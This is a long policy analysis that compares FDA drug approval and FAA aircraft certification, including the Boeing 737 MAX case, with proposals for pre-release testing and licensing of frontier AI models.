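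Since 1992, companies have also paid fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, now more than $4 million for an application with new clinical data. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient agency. This avoids the problem of AI developers shopping for a lenient evaluator, which would arise with independent verification organizations. But AI Now warns that the companies paying the fees gain influence over the FDA because it must regularly submit its budgets to them.

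The fees came with deadlines, which may also have affected the reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data, and few drugs are withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The FDA sometimes approves a drug early on a surrogate end point, such as a shrinking tumour, that it expects to predict longer life. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, but it has less to gain from finishing them once the drug is selling. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 its confirmatory trial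 found no benefit, yet the drug stayed on the market until 2023. An AI law that let developers release a model and finish the tests later would risk the same delay.

### What approval costs

The best-known case against the 1962 law is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed almost all of the decline to the law. He found little evidence that companies had sold many ineffective drugs before 1962. By his estimate, the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

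Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. That is a large increase, but much of the decline had other causes.

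Later evidence also undermines Peltzman's claim about ineffective drugs. The 1962 law led the FDA to re-examine medicines already on the market, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Some may have failed only because nobody had tested them well, but patients had been paying for them without good evidence that they worked.

Slow reviews can lead to deaths even when the evidence standard is right. The FDA hired more reviewers after companies began paying fees. Its median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to congressional auditors. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years. Such estimates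 depend heavily on how much each drug helps, but they suggest that a well-staffed regulator can prevent much of the harm from delay without asking for less evidence.

Any agency that approved AI models would need money for the same reason. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) supports mandatory vetting and argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, 480 times as much, though the FDA also regulates food, medical devices and much else. Overseeing a handful of frontier developers wouldn't require an agency of that size, but without enough reviewers, models would have to wait in a queue for approval.

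### Why AI models are harder to approve

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for drug-style approval of frontier AI exist yet. One difficulty is defining the product. Patients take the same molecule that the drug company tested. An AI developer may update its model every month, and customers can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Requiring approval for every update could mean 12 reviews a year, but exempting all updates would let a developer get a weak version approved and then make it dangerous. The FDA handles a similar problem by requiring fresh approval for major changes to a drug, but it is much harder to predict how a change to a model will affect its abilities.

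Regulators also know much less about what could go wrong with a model than with a drug. They have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know how to look for it and can estimate its probability. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for an AI-assisted epidemic, because there is no sample of past cases and a malicious user won't behave like a random patient. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which missed the danger because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

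Tests for catastrophic risk therefore have to rely on something like surrogate end points. Testers might measure how much a model helps volunteers in a laboratory and treat the result as a sign of how much it would help a terrorist. Surrogates can mislead even in medicine. Doctors once gave two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. A large trial that measured deaths instead found that 63 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of similar size. The trial corrected the mistake, but regulators can't wait for catastrophes to find out whether an AI test was a good surrogate.

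A drug's benefits and risks also mostly fall on the person who takes it, who can discuss them with a doctor, but someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital endangers patients who never chose to use the model. If another country approves a dangerous drug, Americans can largely keep it out of their pharmacies, but a dangerous model released abroad could still be used against them. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines.

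The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging. Europe once had weaker rules than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard rather than lowering it, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. The FDA began in 1906 with powers to act only after drugs were on sale, and gained stronger ones as science and experience improved. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulation could develop in the same way, with reporting rules and better tests preparing for an approval system. They recognise that this approach is dangerous, because drug laws advanced after disasters and the worst AI disasters might be impossible to recover from.

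### Where approval should come in

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" differ on what the regulator should approve. AI Now thinks drug-style approval best suits particular applications, such as software that reads medical scans, because a regulator can check whether each one works for its purpose. A general-purpose model is much harder to judge because nobody can list all its uses in advance. For those models, AI Now would at least require good documentation, and it suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide.

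The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends approval for general-purpose models before sale, and a further approval for high-risk uses. It bases this on the FDA's treatment of the riskiest medical devices. The institute accepts that approval could favour large companies and make regulators depend on industry expertise. It also wants developers to notify regulators of large training runs.

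These proposals address different dangers. Approving a hospital's software can catch bad diagnoses, but it can't stop a terrorist from using the underlying model directly. To address the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws cover, regulators would have to examine the model itself, even though that is harder.

*Certified Safe* would also require permission before training. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 operations would have to describe its model, training schedule, safety measures and security, and predict the model's abilities at several points during training. Suppose A predicts that its half-trained model will help volunteers complete 15 to 20 percent of a dangerous task, but in a test they complete 35 percent. The regulator could pause training, much as the FDA can stop a trial. A would have reason to predict accurately, because it would risk a pause if its estimate were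 too low and have to pay for extra security if it were too high. After training, A would need a second approval to release the model, based on tests it had agreed on with the regulator.

Requiring permission before training would cover more of the research race than approval at release, and would reduce the risk that someone steals a model before it goes on sale. Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model is still useful to a thief or to its own developer. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that developers might secretly use unapproved models, and that officials don't yet have a complete list of safety requirements or reliable tests for them. Mistakes would also do the most damage when approval comes before training, because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

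Approval at any stage needs a published standard. Drug companies and FDA staff usually agree in advance on what a trial has to show. According to *What Should Be Done*, nobody, including officials, knew in June 2026 what a developer had to do to get a model cleared under the White House's voluntary testing order. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to a precedent for publishing the threshold but not the tests. US export controls have long listed limits such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. With a published threshold, a company that feared the political retaliation the Cato Institute warns of could at least show that it had met the standard.

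### The objection from delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose AI model could do more harm than delaying a single drug, because the delay could slow medical research, cybersecurity and many other kinds of work at once. The article attributes thousands of deaths a year to FDA delays in approving beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, but doesn't show how that number was calculated. It also argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but rarely notices the people who die waiting for a good one.

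The cost of a delay depends on how long it lasts and what people can use in the meantime. Suppose a new model would bring $120 billion in benefits a year, but people could get 80 percent of those benefits from models already on sale. A month's delay then costs $2 billion. To justify that delay, the tests would have to reduce the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A ten-month delay would cost $20 billion, so the reduction would have to be more than 2 points.

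The article compares AI models, which may last only 10 to 15 months, with drugs that take 10 to 15 years to develop. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* puts the average time from early discovery to approval at 8.5 years. But most of that time is spent finding and testing the drug, and the FDA's final review takes less than a year. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can be much faster than waiting to see whether patients survive. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed pre-release reviews lasting up to 30 days, voluntary at first and mandatory later, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

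Regulators can also let some people use a product while still reviewing it. The FDA sometimes allows seriously ill patients to take unapproved drugs. Similarly, a developer could give a new model to people who defend hospitals from cyberattacks before releasing it to everyone. The article supports early access for defenders.

These replies work for a short review that ends on time, but the FDA's history gives some reason to doubt that a review would stay short. The FDA's limit was 60 days in 1938 and 180 days in 1962, and its goal for a standard application is now ten months. Some of the added time brought much better evidence, but an AI regulator could also become slower without becoming more useful. Congress could give the regulator enough staff to meet its deadlines and require it to publish its review times.

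The article also argues that requiring approval for AI models could violate the First Amendment, because models produce speech. A faster review wouldn't solve that problem. A law limited to abilities such as helping to make weapons would probably be easier to defend than one that let officials judge a model's opinions, but the courts would have to decide.

### What transfers at each stage

| Stage | Medicines | Counterpart for frontier AI | How well it transfers |
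|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | FDA reviews animal tests and can block the trial | Review of security and safety plans before a large training run | Partly; officials must rely on predictions about an unfinished model |
| Trials | Small groups first, then thousands; FDA can stop a trial | Tests during training, then limited access before wider release | Well for gradual exposure; poorly for estimating rare catastrophes |
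| Application | All results, good and bad | All safety tests, with comparisons chosen in advance | Well, if officials can check the developer's records |
| Decision | No sale until the FDA approves the drug for a stated use | No release until the model meets a published standard | Well as an incentive to test; harder as a judgement of safety, because uses are so varied |
| Manufacturing | Inspectors check that the factory can make the drug reliably | Checks that the released model and its safeguards match those tested | Well for models on the developer's servers; poorly once the weights are public |
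| After sale | Side-effect reports, further studies and withdrawal | Incident reports, repeated tests and withdrawal | Partly; developers can update a hosted model quickly but can't recall published weights |
| Major changes | New approval needed | New review after changes that could add dangerous abilities | Partly; small changes can have large effects, and customers can make their own |

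## How aircraft are certified, and what carries over

Drug regulators approve a medicine and inspect the factory that makes it. Aviation regulators do the same for aircraft, and they also license the companies that use the aircraft and the people who fly them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles all of the aviation approvals, and an airline passenger depends on five of them.

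| What the FAA approves | Who needs the approval | A fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Manufacturer | One broken sensor can make the aircraft dive |
| Factory | Manufacturer | Workers leave out bolts |
| Each aircraft | Owner | The aircraft doesn't match the approved design |
| Airline | Airline | Managers skimp on maintenance or training |
| Crew | Pilots, mechanics and dispatchers | A pilot has never practised an engine failure |

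A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. A calculation is enough for some rules, but others need a test, such as showing that a full load of passengers can leave the aircraft within 90 seconds using only half the exits. After approving the design, the FAA checks that the factory can consistently build aircraft to that design, then certifies each aircraft.

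The FAA's certification service also oversees aircraft already in use, according to the agency's *A Blueprint for AIR Transformation*. If a part starts to crack, the FAA can order every owner to replace it by a fixed date, after which an aircraft with the old part can't legally fly.

### Investigations and protected reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airline accidents. It is independent of the FAA, which matters because the FAA's own decisions may have contributed to a crash. The board can demand evidence and publish its findings, but it can't make rules or punish anyone. The law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can look for causes without deciding who should pay.

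Crashes are too rare to reveal most dangers, so pilots also report near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a national reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty, although this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

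### One in a billion

For airliners, a failure that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must be "extremely improbable". In FAA guidance, that means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived this number from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. To make new designs at least as safe, regulators allowed one accident caused by system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft could have about 100 different catastrophic system failures, so they allowed each one to occur at most once per billion hours.

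Nobody can directly test whether an aircraft has fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To be 95 percent confident, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead break a catastrophe down into smaller failures that they can measure.

Suppose an aircraft goes out of control only if two computers fail in the same hour, and tests show that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, ten times better than the target of once in a billion. But if the computers share a power supply that fails once in 10 million hours, the risk is about 100 times too high. Engineers therefore look for anything that could disable both computers at once, such as a fire or a mechanic's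 mistake. They also have to assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it seems.

This method doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code can cause the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Regulators therefore judge how the manufacturer developed the software instead of asking for a failure rate. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and test it thoroughly against them.

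The target also depends on how engineers classify a failure. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work harder but shouldn't cause a crash, is allowed to happen once in 100,000 hours. If engineers wrongly put a catastrophic failure in this class, they allow it to happen 10,000 times as often.

### Airline profits and accidents

Large US airlines follow the same FAA safety rules but compete hard on price, so their record can help show whether common rules protect safety from commercial pressure. Since 1978, the government has let airlines choose their own routes and fares. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who argued in 1990 that the resulting price competition had harmed safety.

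Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no increase in accident risk after 1978. She did find a link between an airline's profits and its accidents the following year. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. She used the previous year's margin so that losses caused by a crash would not be mistaken for a cause of it. She also controlled for factors such as the number and length of flights, airline experience and conditions in Alaska.

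In Rose's basic model, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the high profits and the low accident rates.

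The next table shows what her estimates imply if an airline's margin falls by 10 percentage points. An incident is a hazardous event that doesn't cause serious injury or damage.

| Size of airline | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 23% to 32% more | 51% to 130% more |
| Medium | 4% to 20% more | 21% to 31% more |
| Large | 2% fewer to 7% more | 7% to 13% fewer |

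Chance could explain the differences between sizes in the accident column, but not those in the incident column. However, incident figures depend partly on what airlines choose to report, and a careful airline may report more incidents.

Rose suggests that the FAA may inspect the largest airlines more closely, leaving smaller ones freer to cut spending on safety. If so, enforcement matters as much as having the same rule for everyone. But large airlines may also find it easier to borrow in a bad year, and she can't separate the two explanations with her data.

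A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, however, found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. The danger may therefore be greatest when managers are close to a target and a small saving would help them reach it. An AI developer a week behind a launch date could be similarly tempted to cut back on safety, even if it has plenty of money.

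The airline evidence suggests that common rules don't fully protect safety from financial pressure, but the effect Rose found is modest. In one version of her model, accident rates fell by about 7 percent a year for other reasons, so a fairly bad financial year set an average airline back about one year in reducing accidents. We can't tell how much larger the effect would have been without the rules, because we have no unregulated airlines to compare.

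### One level of safety

Rose's study left out commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft under looser rules. In *Commuter and Large Air Carriers*, a report for Congress, Moore (1995) notes that commuters were only a small part of the industry when the rules developed in the 1960s.

The two sets of rules began with a sensible distinction. From 1953, aircraft weighing up to 12,500 pounds could operate as air taxis with fewer than ten passengers. But in the late 1960s, manufacturers began building aircraft below that weight with almost 20 seats, and some air taxi companies flew them on regular services. After 1978, large airlines stopped serving many small towns, and commuter airlines replaced them. By 1993, commuter airlines were carrying about 25 million passengers a year, many of whom had bought their tickets from a major airline.

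Some manufacturers kept new aircraft at 19 seats to qualify for looser design rules, even as their technology caught up with that of large airliners. The FAA admitted in *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995) that, with hindsight, it might have tried to keep one set of requirements from the start.

After several fatal crashes, the NTSB recommended in November 1994 that commuter airlines follow the large airlines' rules wherever possible. The FAA estimated that commuter airlines would have 67 fewer accidents over 15 years if their accident rate matched that of the large airlines. The journalist Ramon Lopez reported that the regional airlines tried to weaken the FAA's proposal. In December 1995, the FAA issued a final rule for scheduled flights in aircraft with ten or more seats. According to FlightGlobal, the agency had compromised on some equipment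 and deadlines.

Opponents replied that commuter airlines' accident rates had already fallen sharply and were no higher than the large airlines' if flights in places like Alaska were left out. They also warned that companies would avoid the new rules by switching to aircraft with nine seats or fewer, which had even worse accident records. The FAA took that warning seriously and gave companies longer to replace or upgrade their aircraft, though it brought in the rules on training and dispatchers quickly.

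A legislator setting a compute threshold for AI faces the same problem. If the duties start at 10^26 operations, a developer can stop at 9 × 10^25, much as manufacturers stopped at 19 seats. Legislators could also adapt the FAA's timetable for new entrants, requiring them to report incidents and monitor their tests immediately but giving them longer to build expensive security.

Airlines bound by the same rules still differed in how careful they were. In 2009, the captain of a regional aircraft flying under Continental's name responded wrongly to a stall warning, and the aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress then ordered higher training and experience requirements for airline pilots.

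### When different standards make sense

The FAA doesn't hold a private pilot in a two-seat aircraft to airline standards, an approach it calls a "safety continuum". According to the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), this means weighing an acceptable level of safety against the burden on society of achieving it. The rule replaced detailed design requirements for small aircraft with broader safety goals, and let manufacturers use industry standards to meet them.

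The FAA had good reason to change its old rules for certifying small aircraft. In a 2011 plan, it noted that the rules had increasingly focused on fast, complex models, which made simple ones harder to certify. Some pilots went without the latest equipment or brought uncertified handheld devices that could distract them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The new rule took effect in August 2017, and the FAA expected it to get safety equipment into aircraft sooner and at lower cost, according to the foundation's *New Rule on Small Airplane Certification Takes Effect in U.S.* (2017).

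Suppose a fully certified warning device prevents 10 percent of fatal accidents in the aircraft that carry it, but costs so much that only one owner in ten buys it. It then prevents 1 percent of all fatal accidents. If a looser standard allows a simpler device that prevents 8 percent in the aircraft that carry it, and six owners in ten buy it, that device prevents 4.8 percent of all fatal accidents and saves more lives.

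The continuum is compatible with one level of safety for airlines. A private pilot knowingly accepts most of the risk, while an airline passenger can't inspect the aircraft and expects the same care on every leg of a trip. For AI, the same reasoning supports tiers based on how dangerous a model is, not on how large its developer is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's rules didn't prevent two crashes of a new Boeing airliner, the 737 MAX, that killed 346 people. In December 2010, Boeing's European rival Airbus had launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular aircraft. Boeing could have designed a new aircraft in response, but in August 2011 it chose the faster option of fitting larger engines to the 737, which dated from the 1960s.

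The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. They also rejected an engineer's request for an extra speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to more pilot training.

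Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new model without time in a simulator, so Boeing made this a design goal for the 737 MAX. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Customers therefore rewarded Boeing for making the MAX seem as much like the old 737 as possible.

Certification rules are also less strict for a changed design than for a new one. Because the MAX was a version of an approved aircraft, parts of it could meet older standards. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern system that helps pilots prioritise warnings, accepting that installing it would be impractical and expensive.

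#### A new system with one sensor

The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" |
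| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" |
| December 2015 | A Boeing employee who does certification work for the FAA asks whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS |
| March 2016 | Boeing managers approve a more powerful MCAS; hours later, the FAA agrees to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual |
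| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the MAX |
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| March 10, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX, after China, the EU and Canada |

In both crashes, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified a false activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds, but most pilots didn't know MCAS existed. The classification allowed everyone to follow the one-in-a-billion rule while holding MCAS to the wrong target.

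Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service when the FAA grounded them. Even if all of them had flown 12 hours a day since the first passenger flight in May 2017, the crash rate from two crashes would be at least 600 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure.

#### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA has far too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer still pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

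Four such employees knew about the test pilot's slow response, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. One of them had also agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. The FAA officials who approved removing MCAS from the manual didn't know that Boeing had just made the system more powerful.

The committee acknowledged that some of these failures to speak up broke no FAA rule. It also couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign of MCAS with the change to the manual. Democratic staff wrote the report, and committee Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department had defended the FAA's delegation system in January 2020.

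Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators also found that bad sensor data had activated MCAS, so the basic technical account doesn't depend on the House report. Boeing's documents show that cost and training affected how the company described the system. They are weaker evidence that competition led engineers to rely on one sensor, a decision that may have been an honest mistake.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, helped them switch off the motor that was pushing the nose down. After landing, the captain reported some of the warnings but not how the crew had regained control, so the next crew didn't have information that might have saved them.

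After the first MAX crash, the FAA had a chance to prevent the second. It told pilots how to respond to the problem and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

Boeing couldn't skip certification the way developer B could skip its tests, because it couldn't sell an uncertified aircraft. But it had a reason to persuade the FAA that the MAX needed less scrutiny. An AI developer could also seek less scrutiny by describing a new ability as a small improvement, especially if its own staff decided which tests to run.

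#### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical design features. It must also approve the manufacturers' employees who do delegated work, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them.

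The reform didn't end commercial pressure. The act required modern warning systems on aircraft certified after December 2022, but two versions of Boeing's MAX were still awaiting approval that month, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. In February 2024, an expert panel that the act had created found that Boeing's delegated staff could still face retaliation.

A month earlier, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, so Boeing had nothing to gain by rushing to build more.

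### Amodei's proposal for AI

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants mandatory outside testing for the four risks in Anthropic's framework, which came out the same day, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse releases. Either an agency or authorised private organisations could do the testing.

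Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws. Amodei argues that stricter rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have missed the real dangers, but that the risks are now clear enough to regulate. He adds that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need tougher rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

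The comparison with aviation is useful for arguing that AI developers shouldn't have the final say on whether their own systems are safe, since a company can't put passengers on an airliner just because its own engineers consider it safe. It is less useful for deciding what the tests should be.

#### No accident rate to start from

AI has had no catastrophes of the kind these laws cover, so regulators can't work backwards from an accident rate as they did for aircraft. It is also unclear what unit an acceptable rate should use. If people send a model a billion requests a day, one disaster per billion requests would mean one a day on average.

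The assumption that failures happen at random, which may suit a sensor, also doesn't hold when attackers keep trying different ways to get around a model's safeguards. Suppose the safeguards fail in one of 10,000 attempts. Someone who makes 50,000 independent attempts with an automated program then has a better than 99 percent chance of getting through.

Regulators could instead judge how a company developed its model, as they do with aviation software. But engineers can't trace a model's billions of learned numbers back to written requirements the way they trace conventional code. They can more easily trace the safeguards around the model, including rules on who can use it, what it can connect to and when monitoring software must stop it. A certificate for those safeguards would cover less than one for the whole model, but it would rest on better evidence.

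#### Unsettled tests and fast changes

The 90-second evacuation test has a clear pass mark that every manufacturer knows in advance. Frontier AI has no comparable test for biological weapons or loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators. Under its proposal, evaluators would also be rated and assigned to prevent evaluator shopping, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This would address a weakness that the FAA's delegation system shares, but evaluators would still need an agreed test.

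There is also less time to certify an AI model than an aircraft. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012 and got approval about five years later, in March 2017, while a frontier model may last little more than a year. Requiring new approval only for major changes, as the FDA does, would save time, but MCAS shows how easily a company can make an important change look minor. Developers should therefore have to report any change that gives a model new tools, weakens its safeguards or raises its score on a dangerous test, whatever the company calls the update.

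AI also lacks some of aviation's safeguards. Pilots train for emergencies and can lose their licences, while most people who use a model are untrained and unlicensed. A developer can make up for part of this by limiting its riskiest tools to customers it has vetted, which is more like licensing an airline than licensing a pilot.

#### Incident reporting and investigation

Incident reporting would transfer more easily, because it doesn't require anyone to know the probability of a disaster. Amodei wants developers to promptly report incidents in his four risk areas. The rules could also borrow from aviation a channel for reporting near misses, with protection for the employees who use it. If OpenAI's staff had used such a channel in May 2026, an outside body could have warned other developers to check their own tests.

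Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but a detailed report about a new model might identify a single team at one of six companies, so the outside body might have to share only the weakness and its fix. The protection should cover only the employee, so that a company couldn't escape a penalty by reporting a violation it had chosen to commit.

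Amodei's list doesn't include an independent investigator like the NTSB, but the case for one is strong. A public board could demand the records that METR couldn't get under its agreement with OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and could interview managers without asking permission. The board should be separate from the agency that approves models, since an investigator may need to criticise the approval, as several investigators did after the MAX crashes.

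### Recognition between countries

Airliners cross borders, so countries need a way to trust each other's approvals. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, they recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these meet international minimum standards. The United States and the EU go further. One authority does the main review of a design, and the other concentrates on selected subjects. For small aircraft, for example, one FAA list identifies subjects linked to known safety problems.

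Recognition doesn't oblige a country to accept bad work. The EU barred Lion Air from 2007 to 2016. After the MAX crashes, European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves and cleared it about two months after the FAA did.

American and European AI testers could start by following the same test procedure, a smaller step than a shared certificate. Each could then use the other's results and repeat only the tests it had reason to doubt.
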